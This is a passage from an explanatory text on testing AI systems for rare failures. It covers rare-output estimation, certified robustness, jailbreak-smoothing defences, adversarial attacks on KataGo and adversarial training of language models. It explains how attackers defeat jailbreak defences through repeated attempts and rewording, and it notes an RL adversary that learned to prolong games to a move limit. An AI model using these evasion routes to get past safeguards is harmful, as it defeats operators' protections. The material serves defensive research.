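Failures can also be rare because few inputs trigger them. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied models that always choose the likeliest next token, so only the input is random. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code, and estimated how often each would lead a small model to output one particular token. To find the true probabilities, they ran 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each of three models. They then tested the estimation methods on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, limiting each method to 65,536 runs of the model.

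Two of the four methods were forms of importance sampling on the input. One raised the probability of individual input tokens that made the target more likely, treating each position separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could find combinations of tokens. The first method did better on smaller models and the random walk did better on larger ones, where interactions between tokens probably matter more.

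The other two methods, which the paper calls activation extrapolation, estimate the probability without searching for an input that triggers the target. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) records the model's activations just before the output and splits each one into a part that bears on the target token and a remainder. Pairing every part with every remainder turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and QLD counts how many of these would produce the target. The estimate is valid only if the parts and the remainders are independent. The second method, the simplest of all, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the top score.

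Wu and Hilton ranked both forms of importance sampling above QLD, and QLD above the bell curve, which was barely better than guessing one constant for every token. They still consider extrapolation worth pursuing, because importance sampling can succeed only if its search finds a triggering input. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

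Wu and Hilton ranked the methods after adjusting each one's estimates with a curve fitted to the known true probabilities, because many of the raw estimates were zero and their scoring formula is undefined at zero. A tester who needed these methods would not know the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same inputs and models without the adjustment, using a score that remains finite at zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no triggering input. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

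Parulekar and Liu added a method based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely events. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method starts with a population of activations and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice. It replaces the low-scoring activations with slightly varied copies of the rest, then repeats this with a higher threshold until the remaining activations produce the target. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept at each step.

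Which method scored best depended on how the score penalized errors. When it penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat all the older methods on two of the three models and tied with QLD on the third. When it penalized underestimates much more, as Wu and Hilton's own formula does, QLD scored best because it tends to guess high. Their formula penalizes an estimate ten times too low nearly five times as much as one ten times too high. Anyone comparing such methods should therefore decide, before looking at the ranking, how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.

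The reference values are also imprecise for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs. All of these experiments estimate the probability of a single output token, in models of at most four layers. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about one particular token could filter it out, and that the failures people fear involve long outputs or actions in the world.

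### When real use differs from the test

These estimates hold only for the distribution the tester sampled. If a change in users makes no query more than *r* times as common, the average failure rate can rise at most *r*-fold. For example, when *r* is 100, a bound of one in a million becomes one in 10,000. This limit doesn't apply if users start sending a kind of query that was missing from the test. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, and updating the forecast after release as new queries come in.

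The fitted tail can also have the wrong shape. Suppose one query in 10,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model fail every time, and all other queries follow the Gumbel pattern in the worked example. A test of 1,000 queries will miss the phrase 90% of the time. The forecast worst-query risk at 100,000 queries will then be 0.02, when the true figure is almost certainly 1. KataGo's failure was of this type. Ring-shaped groups are rare in ordinary games, and extrapolating from its mistakes in other positions would have given no reason to expect the losses. Parulekar and Liu saw a milder form of the problem in their method, which greatly underestimated the probabilities of some tokens, especially on hexadecimal inputs, because the distribution they had fitted to the activations had the wrong tails.

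Importance sampling assumes no particular shape for the tail across queries, but it can miss a kind of failure that the shifted model rarely produces. It also needs the probability the original model gives to each reply, and the methods above need access to the weights to build the shifted version. An outside tester who can only send messages to a company's model therefore cannot use them.

An adaptive attacker undermines the forecasts more, because the attacker chooses the queries. An attacker who finds a query with an elicitation probability of 0.02 needs only about 150 tries for a 95% chance of success, however rare that query is in ordinary traffic. The attacker can also reword a request after each refusal, and Angell and colleagues' results show how much even an innocent rewording can change the probability. Jones and colleagues therefore restrict their misuse forecasts to attackers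 who do not adapt. For the refund agent, a tester can use last month's conversations to forecast how often honest customers will run into a rare error, but needs an attempt curve from an adaptive attacker to estimate what a thief could get.

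## Proving a limit on how badly a system can fail

A search can prove that a system's worst case is at least as bad as the worst failure found, but it can't rule out something worse. A certificate is a proof that performance cannot fall below a stated level for any input in a stated set. If a tester has a search result and a certificate for the same set, the true worst case lies between the two. In limit poker, Johanson and colleagues calculated the worst case exactly, so the two bounds are equal. For most other systems they are far apart.

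The interval is very narrow for one entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers. The leaderboard's main test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and lets an attacker change every colour value in an image by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the best known attack | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
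| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% | – |
| Top of the leaderboard (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |
| Five-layer network (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |

The five-layer network's worst-case accuracy is between 32.24% and 32.64%, so a better attack could lower the measured figure by at most 0.4 points. The top leaderboard entry has only an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy, 73.71%, and bounds like that can only fall as attacks improve. The second-ranked model scored 75.28% under the leaderboard's standard attacks, which would have put it first, but a different attack lowered its score to 73.10%. A 2021 model fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added attack images computed on the model it was built from.

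### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify classifiers of any size because it treats the classifier as a black box. It builds a new classifier that labels an image by a vote over the original classifier's labels for many noisy copies of the image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a procedure for certifying one image.

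1. Add random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Do this 100 times, run the classifier on each noisy copy, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run the classifier on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns the candidate.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound $p_A$ on the true probability of the candidate, at 99.9% confidence. The probability of any other label is then at most $p_B = 1-p_A$.
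4. If $p_A$ is above one half, calculate the certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

The radius is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.99 and $p_B$ = 0.01, the two points are 2.326 and −2.326, so *R* = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. No change to the image smaller than 1.16 can alter the vote. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, known as the ℓ₂ distance.

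The proof limits the damage an attacker can do by shifting the image a distance *d*. The noisy copies of the shifted image overlap heavily with those of the original, so the classifier's answers cannot change much on average. For a given shift, the worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Even for that classifier, the candidate has a probability of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma)$. In the example, this is 91% at a distance of 0.5, 63% at 1.0 and 50% at 1.16, where the candidate can lose the vote. Cohen and colleagues also prove that these probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius.

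The number of copies limits the radius. If 990 of 1,000 copies agree, the lower bound on the probability is about 0.976 and the radius is about 1.0. With the same 99% agreement among 100,000 copies, the radius is about 1.15. Even if all 100,000 agree, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Adding more noise raises that maximum but makes the images harder to recognise. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a tester who certifies 10,000 images should allow for about ten false certificates.

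Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a radius of at least the stated size. They tested 500 images from ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) compared newer methods on the same benchmark in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Best single noise level in the 2025 comparison | Noise level chosen for each image, 2025 |
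|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% | 48.0% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 24.0% | 17.0% |

The middle column uses a 2023 method that removes the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind image generators, before classifying the image. Its first two figures come from a classifier with σ = 0.5. That classifier certifies nothing at a radius of 2.0, so the third figure comes from one with σ = 1. The last column shows Sun and colleagues' method, which uses a second smoothed network to choose the noise for each image. It beats the earlier method that also chooses noise per image at radii up to 1.5, and it gives useful guarantees at every radius in the table with a single system. At radii of 0.5 and 1.0, however, using one well-chosen noise level for all images still does better.

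These figures should not be compared with the attack results on RobustBench, because the allowed changes differ. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 8 steps gives an ℓ₂ distance of about 1.74. In Sun and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, no method certified more than 9% of images at a radius of 1.75, while the five-layer network has a proven accuracy of 32% against the 8-step changes. The tester should therefore decide which changes to allow first, and then look for a proof method that suits them.

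### Checking a network exactly

An exact verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a required property, and either proves that the property holds for the whole set or returns an input that breaks it. Many networks consist of units that output their input when it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). With the on and off units fixed, the network is a linear formula, and finding its lowest value over a simple set is easy. Verification is difficult because the units switch on and off as the input varies.

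Suppose a tiny network computes 1.5 − *u* − *v*, where *u* is the positive part of *x* and *v* is the positive part of −*x*, and a verifier must prove that the output stays above zero for every *x* from −1 to 1. A quick method takes the range of each unit separately. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the method guarantees only that the output is at least 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which is too low to prove this. But *u* and *v* can't both be positive. If the verifier treats *x* ≥ 0 and *x* ≤ 0 as separate cases, one unit is zero in each case, so the output is always at least 0.5.

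The quick method never certifies a false property but may fail to certify a true one. An exact method keeps splitting the problem into cases until it has settled them all. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided units can produce about a billion. Good verifiers use the quick bounds to find units that can't switch anywhere in the input set, and split cases only on the others. A larger network has more units to settle, and a larger input set leaves more of them undecided. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had scaled past networks of about 100,000 units, and that networks of that size had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn.

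The tools have improved since then. Thirteen entered the 2026 competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs the quick bounds on graphics processors and combines them with splitting. For smaller networks, it can also use a general solver for optimisation with yes-or-no variables. Some of the benchmarks use fairly large image networks, but a tool can enter a benchmark without proving anything about the networks in it. A tool scores zero on any problem it doesn't finish in time, and the time limits for each benchmark can total at most six hours. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

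Under the competition's rules, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it could both count as correct. The 2026 rules no longer allow any tolerance on the input. Rounding remains a problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic and computers round. If a network only narrowly satisfies a property, it may behave differently when run than it does in the proof.

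### The dispute over what certificates are worth

A position paper, *Position* (2025), argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security. One of its objections, which it calls the paradox of detection without distinction, is that the smoothing theorem guarantees only that the label will not change nearby, whether or not that label is correct. An attacker who moves an image well past the protected distance, into a region where the classifier is confidently wrong, can therefore get a wrong answer certified. Attackers have done this to recent certified defences on ImageNet. The classifier's operator sees only the image that arrived and cannot tell from the certificate whether someone tampered with it.

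The paper also objects that mathematical distances match real attackers poorly and that certification takes too much computing time. The figures above partly support both points. A radius of 1.16 lets an attacker change 1,000 colour values by about 9 steps each, but if the attacker changes every value in a 224-by-224 colour image equally, each can move by less than one step. Cropping the picture or photographing it from another angle changes it far more than this. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. On CIFAR-10, with newer hardware and a tenth as many copies, Sun and colleagues report 14 seconds per image for standard smoothing and 23 seconds for their own method. Published radii could also help an attacker by revealing which inputs have the least protection.

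People who build certificates reply that defences without proofs are worse. Cohen and colleagues point out that most of these defences later failed against stronger attacks, and Sun and colleagues give the same reason for working on proofs. When a defence without a proof appears to hold, a tester knows only that a particular attack did not succeed. Certification also need not slow down every prediction. A vote over 100 copies took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds per image, and the slow step is needed only to calculate a radius.

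Much of the disagreement arises because people use certificates in two different ways. A certificate is a weak alarm on live inputs, for the reason given in the position paper. Measuring certified accuracy on a test set with known answers avoids the problem of certified mistakes, because an image counts only if its predicted label is right. The result is a lower limit on worst-case accuracy for that set of changes, which no search can provide. The mismatch with real attackers matters for both uses, and a better proof of the same kind would not fix it.

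The certificate also does not prevent the smoothed classifier from abstaining. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can stay inside the certified radius and push the vote so close to a tie that the classifier often abstains. In a braking system that relies on a camera, an abstention may be as bad as a wrong label.

### Certificates for language models

Bell-curve noise does not carry over directly to text, because there is no such thing as a word plus 0.3. Smoothing for language models instead damages the prompt at random. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, makes *N* copies of a prompt, changes some of the characters in each, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the probability that the defence holds is

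$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}a^t(1-a)^{N-t}$$

where *a* is the probability that a single altered copy does not produce a jailbreak. With ten copies and *a* = 0.7, the defence holds about 95% of the time. With *a* = 0.4, it holds only 37% of the time, so voting helps only when most altered copies already defeat the attack.

To calculate *a*, the proof assumes that the attacker has appended a string to the request and that the attack always fails once *k* or more characters of this string have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the second assumption rarely holds in practice. It tested two well-known attacks, one that searches for a string using the model's gradients and one that rewrites the request in ordinary language. Their success rates fell exponentially as more characters changed, rather than dropping suddenly to zero. The paper instead assumes that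 an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after *k* changes, and estimates the decay from data. This weaker assumption is more realistic, but the guarantee now depends on measurements of known attacks, so it doesn't cover an attacker who designs a prompt to survive character changes.

A 95% guarantee of this kind covers only one attempt. The software draws new copies for each attempt, so if the defence holds 95% of the time, an attacker who sends the same prompt 100 times has about a 99% chance of getting through at least once.

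*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes a defense that deletes random parts of the prompt but keeps fixed parts, such as the system's instructions. Deletion can give a guarantee without assumptions about the attack, because a copy that leaves out all of the attacker's changes is identical to a copy of the original prompt. Suppose a prompt has 100 words, the attacker replaces five of them, and each copy keeps ten words at random. About 58% of copies contain none of the replaced words. If the model refuses more than 92% of the copies of the original prompt, it must still refuse most copies of the altered one. If the attacker replaces ten words, only 33% of copies are unaffected, so a majority is no longer guaranteed. Keeping five words in each copy would restore the guarantee, but five words out of 100 are often too few to convey what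 the user wants.

These methods cover only attacks that change a limited number of characters or words, but a person who wants a forbidden answer can rewrite the whole request. Angell and colleagues' rewordings kept a request's meaning but could make a harmful answer far more likely, and they would exceed almost any such limit. It is not obvious what limit to use instead, since two requests can mean the same thing and share almost no words.

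Language model outputs also make a guarantee harder to prove. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so its votes are easy to count, but a language model's replies must first be sorted into harmful and harmless. The guarantee is then no more reliable than the judge that sorts them. A developer can prove more about the refund agent's actions than about its text, because a program outside the model can block every refund after 30 days, whatever the customer writes.

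## Retraining Go programs against the attacks found

When no proof is available, a developer can train a system on its known failures and then check whether an attacker can find new ones. David Wu began training KataGo against the cyclic attack in December 2022, after the attack came to light. Tseng and colleagues tested his defence and two of their own. They froze each defended program and trained an adversary against it under the same conditions as Wang and colleagues. All three programs lost a large share of their games to the new adversaries, usually to another version of the cyclic attack.

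### Training on cyclic positions

Wu defended KataGo by starting only about 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. KataGo learned from playing both sides. As Go players online found other kinds of cyclic attack, the share of these games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

By May 2023, the retrained network could win 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary without any search, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page of game records from FAR AI. The researchers then fine-tuned the adversary by training it further against the new network. The fine-tuned adversary won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still captured a ring of stones, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

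The KataGo network of December 2023 had received 3.3 times as much of this training and never lost to the original adversary. In the introduction to their paper, Tseng and colleagues report that fine-tuning the adversary brought its win rate back up from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the compute used for the defence. They do not say how many visits KataGo had in those games. It was probably fewer than 4,096, since the fine-tuned adversary won 65% of games at that number.

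In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and from a new one, the gift attack, to KataGo's training. The table shows the results before and after this change.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Fixed-shape ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Fixed-shape ring | 65,536 | 27% |
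| May 2024 | Gift | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Fixed-shape ring | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Large ring (trained later) | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Large ring (trained later) | 65,536 | 56% |

The fixed-shape adversary builds nearly the same small group inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it was pushed towards a narrow attack because the extra training had left fewer ways to attack. The large-ring adversary builds a bigger, more elongated ring. Fine-tuning it took 293 GPU-days, 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network, but it started from an adversary that had already taken 3,378 GPU-days to train.

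Instead of a ring, the gift attack uses the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary keeps a group with only one eye inside KataGo's territory, where it should die. KataGo then needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo cannot immediately take one stone back, because this would recreate an earlier position. The adversary uses the delay to make a second eye, and the group lives. KataGo would gain nothing from the gift even without the superko rule, and the network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

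Wu found that the network's predictions in the gift adversary's positions stay the same when he changes the superko rule. The same shape is common in ordinary games, where the order of moves usually makes it harmless. He thinks the network learned to treat it as harmless everywhere. Older KataGo networks also misjudge these positions, so the weakness probably did not come from the training on rings. The mistake shows up within two or three moves, and a deeper search usually catches it. The gift adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo has more than 1,024 visits.

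FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* describes how Pelrine copied all three attacks without computer help against the December 2023 network. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo did not search. The fixed-shape attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. He won with the large-ring attack on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo directly against an adversary, starting from the 2022 KataGo network and Wang and colleagues' finished adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. When its win rate levelled off, the researchers froze KataGo and trained the adversary further against it. The method needs no hand-written positions, but most of its compute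 goes to training the adversaries, which took 5,114 GPU-days over nine rounds, compared with 282 for KataGo.

With at least 16 visits, each retrained KataGo usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. At 256 visits it won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary, but it rarely reached 100%, even though that adversary was poor at ordinary Go. With very little search, it remained easy to beat. The training also made KataGo somewhat weaker. The original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final version when both had 4,096 visits.

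The ninth adversary was trained against this final version, which was not then trained against it. With 26% as much training compute as its victim, the adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries captured rings. They varied the ring's size and position and the group inside it, but a person who knew how to stop one version of the attack could almost certainly stop them all.

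The researchers also trained two adversaries without playing them against the intermediate versions of KataGo. One started from an early version of Wang and colleagues' adversary that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack, and it still found a cyclic attack. It leaves many of its own stones open to capture and leads KataGo to build a ring held together partly by bamboo joints, which are pairs of stones with a gap between them that normally form safe connections. It then threatens to split one of these joints. KataGo protects the joint when it should capture some of the vulnerable stones, and loses the whole ring. This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Its training used 5% as much compute as its victim's.

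The other adversary started from Wang and colleagues' finished adversary. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Its training levelled off, whereas the original adversary had gone on to beat the undefended KataGo at much higher search. The nine rounds made KataGo harder to attack but did not make it safe.

### Replacing the convolutional network

The third defence uses a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, to test whether convolution causes the weakness, as Wu's theory of double-counted liberties suggests. The transformer divides the board into patches of two by two points, and in every layer each patch can use information from all the others, not just its neighbours.

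Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer of this kind from scratch, using KataGo's self-play method and 563 GPU-days of compute. They estimate that it plays at the level of the top human professionals when given 32,768 visits, and better than any human when given 65,536. *Vision transformer*, another FAR AI page of game records, describes three games against professionals. The program beat Yilun Yang and won one of two games against Ryan Li. Li won the other after an opening pattern that early KataGo networks also misplayed until the developers added hand-made examples of it to the training.

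Wang and colleagues' adversary had trained only against convolutional networks, yet it won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at that setting with a cyclic attack. The fine-tuning alone took 73% as much compute as training the transformer. That ratio is high partly because the transformer was trained with only about a fortieth of the compute used for the 2022 KataGo network.

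In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a better result for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They trained this network and a purely convolutional one with the same number of layer blocks on a million games between strong amateurs. Each network then played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings in which a ring had already formed. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games and the mixed network lost 24%.

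The mixed network was also stronger in ordinary play, so the design may well be worth using. But nobody trained an adversary against it, and the all-transformer program had looked even safer against the original adversary before fine-tuning. The mixed network also still judged the rings poorly. Ju and colleagues measured how well each network predicted who would own the points at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one, compared with 1 for a network that called every point undecided.

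### Why the weakness survives

The transformer's losses show that a program can have this weakness without convolution, but convolution may still contribute to it. Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with the same self-play method, and it became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. In both programs the weakness appeared early in training and showed no sign of fading as they got stronger.

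A 16-layer transformer may also be too shallow to follow a ring around a large board. If so, it should cope better on small boards, but it still lost to its adversary on 13-by-13 boards. The researchers also built an 11-by-11 position in which Black is winning, but at 512 visits the transformer put White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%. They do not rule out that a much deeper network would do better.

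Since every program known to have this weakness had learned by self-play, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. An opponent that evaluates positions the same way as the learner may never try a cyclic attack, so training may never correct the learner's misjudgement of rings. They did not train a comparable program without self-play, so this explanation is untested. Ju and colleagues' results count somewhat against it, because their convolutional network learned only from human games and still lost most of its games from ring positions. But the network was small, and the openings put it in danger from the start.

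Wu's explanation depends less on who plays the training games and more on how varied and rare rings are. Rings differ in whether they have an eye, whether the group inside can live, and how many liberties each neighbouring group has, and these features combine into an enormous number of situations. Ordinary fights between groups are just as varied, but they occur often enough in self-play for KataGo to learn them well. Rings are rare in self-play, and what KataGo learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them. An adversary finds one or two of the resulting errors, more or less by chance, and keeps using them because nothing pushes it to find others.

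This explanation fits the results of retraining better than the others do. KataGo quickly learned to resist each attack it trained on, but a new adversary then found a different ring. The explanation may also explain why hand-made positions could fix a single opening pattern but not the cyclic attack. Nobody knows how many kinds of ring KataGo would have to train on before it learned a general rule, which amateurs learn from a few examples.

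### Proposed remedies

Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, which would require finding them with less compute. Their adversaries took an average of 568 GPU-days per round. At that rate, another hundred rounds would take about 57,000 GPU-days, more than the 41,511 that went into the May 2024 network. One way to reduce the compute is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the network's internal activations during training and doesn't require finding a complete attack first.

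Population training tries to provide variety through the training opponents. In one version, PSRO, the trainer keeps a collection of strategies and repeatedly adds a new one that does well against a mixture of the existing ones. Tseng and colleagues also mention the method behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, which aims to approximate a Nash equilibrium. Neither approach has been tested against the cyclic attack. PSRO may also have the same problem of needing a lot of compute, because a new strategy helps only if its training discovers the attack.

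The last proposal is to keep updating the program while people are attacking it. This changes the threat model, since the attacker no longer has a fixed copy to practise on. Continual updating might suit a program that runs on its developer's servers, but anyone can download a KataGo network and attack it offline.

### An attacker trained after the defence

At 4,096 visits, the large-ring adversary won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network, while the fixed-shape adversary won 3%. Tests using only the attacks the network had trained on would have shown win rates of 0% and 3%, making it look as if Wu had fixed the problem. To measure a defence, the tester has to freeze the defended system and then train an attacker against it.

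Testing a defence can take more compute than training it. The last round of KataGo's retraining took 85 GPU-days, and the adversary that exposed its weakness took 1,005. Testing with less compute can make a defence look better than it is. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did badly against the versions of KataGo they trained against, so a tester who stopped there would have judged those versions robust. The ninth adversary beat all of them, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries had got stuck improving the first attack they found.

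Results also depend on where the adversary's training starts. An adversary that began from an early checkpoint found the gift attack, while those that began from finished cyclic adversaries found more cyclic attacks. One that began from KataGo's own weights made no progress in 50 million training steps. Since it is hard to predict which starting point will work, a tester should try several and report the highest win rate at each of several levels of search. Most of these adversaries trained against victims with at most 512 visits, and some of their attacks still worked at 65,536 visits while others failed at 4,096.

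Testers also need to check how the adversary is winning. During its training, the gift adversary learned to prolong games until they hit a 900-move limit, when the software scored the unfinished board. This happened in 59% of games until the researchers began counting such games as losses, and it stopped once they made the penalty worse than that for any ordinary loss. The adversaries' wins at 512 visits did not come mainly from searching more than KataGo did. When the researchers cut the search of three adversaries from 600 visits to 64, they still won between 55% and 91% of their games.

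As of 4 December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on a newer KataGo network. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because they would have had to adapt their software first. The large-ring adversary's 56% win rate at 65,536 visits probably underestimates the vulnerability of the network they did attack, because the adversary was still improving when they stopped its training to save compute.

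## Narrowing the gap in language models

KataGo's developers could retrain the program or change its design. A company that runs a language model can also run it several times, filter its inputs or outputs, or limit what it can do. Which of these helps depends on why the model fails.

### Voting over several runs

Suppose the refund agent has to decide whether a return qualifies, and on a certain kind of case it decides correctly in 80% of independent runs. The shop can run it five times and follow the majority, which is right with probability

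$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.8^{j}\,0.2^{5-j}\approx 0.94$$

The chance of five correct decisions in a row then rises from 33% to 74%. The gain is larger for an agent that is already reliable. For the nightly invoicing job that succeeds 99% of the time, a vote over five independent runs raises the chance of 100 nights without a failure from 37% to 99.9%.

With 0.4 in place of 0.8, the same calculation gives 32%. A vote favours whatever the model does most often, including its mistakes. If half of a shop's cases are of the 80% kind and half of the 40% kind, voting raises the average from 60% to 63% but lowers the worst kind from 40% to 32%, so the gap between the average and the worst kind widens from 20 points to 31. The same holds for attacks. A lie that wins a forbidden refund in 20% of runs succeeds only 6% of the time against a vote, but one that works in 60% of runs succeeds 68% of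 the time. An agent that fails the same two tasks out of ten on every run scores 80% with or without voting.

These figures assume a choice between two answers. If the wrong runs give many different answers, a right answer that appears in 40% of runs may still win the vote. Voting is wasteful when the user can check answers, because if each run is right 40% of the time, at least one of five runs is right 92% of the time.

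Voting needs no training and lowers the score only on inputs that the model usually gets wrong, but it takes five times the computation. An agent that changes a database also needs five separate copies of it, so that the shop applies one result instead of issuing five refunds. The Princeton study measured low consistency in all 15 of its models, which suggests that many agents could benefit from voting.

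### Training on failures that people find

Other failures turn up only when somebody searches for them. Adversarial training adds those failures to the training data. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, ran an early trial of this on text, described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022). The group had a language model continue three-sentence excerpts from fan fiction, and trained a classifier to reject any continuation in which a character gets hurt. An injury that the classifier let through counted as a failure.

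The researchers trained a first classifier on about 166,000 labelled excerpts, then attacked it in three rounds. Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased such examples to produce 12,514 more. Contractors then made another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements.

The researchers tested the classifiers on 100,033 new excerpts with ordinary continuations, 2,447 of which contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the injuries. Random sampling therefore showed no benefit from the extra training, but searching for failures did. Contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The remaining failures also tended to be milder. In the worst of ten examples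 that fooled the original classifier, a character has lost a hand, while the worst for the final classifier only implies that someone's father is dead.

The contractors' times probably make the final classifier look harder to fool than it is, because the researchers used the same tool and found more blatant injuries than the contractors had. But unlike the patch to KataGo, the training does not seem to have created new weaknesses, since examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones.

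The average-case drawback came from the threshold, which was so strict that each classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts. Readers still judged the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones, preferring them in 49.4% of comparisons, because the generator could always try another sentence. It often had to, since the classifiers rejected 50% to 60% of the sentences it proposed. A refund agent may have no substitute if a filter blocks the one correct action.

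### Training on attacks that the computer makes

Paying people to find attacks is slow, so most recent work has the training procedure make them. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before doing anything else with it. Continuous adversarial training shifts those numbers in whatever direction makes a harmful reply most likely, then trains the model to refuse anyway. Latent adversarial training, which Tseng and colleagues suggested for KataGo, does the same to activations deeper in the network. Neither has to find actual words that would produce the shift. In both cases the trainer looks for the weights θ that achieve

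$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(x+\delta;\theta)\right]$$

where *D* is a set of harmful prompts, δ is a shift from the allowed set Δ, and ℓ is the loss. A further penalty keeps the model's replies to harmless prompts close to what they were. The strength of the shift needs tuning. According to *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (2025), too strong a shift distorts the model's internal representations and may make its output worse, and too weak a shift exposes few failures.

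The formula takes the worst case around each prompt but averages only over the prompts in *D*. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that this is why trained models still comply when someone translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense. To broaden *D*, they start from a harmful answer and use a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write prompts that would lead to it. They generate 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, keep the 16 that work best, and apply continuous adversarial training to those.

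They tested several methods on Meta's Llama-3-8B with 100 harmful requests and five kinds of attack. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded. The fourth comes from XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the last gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

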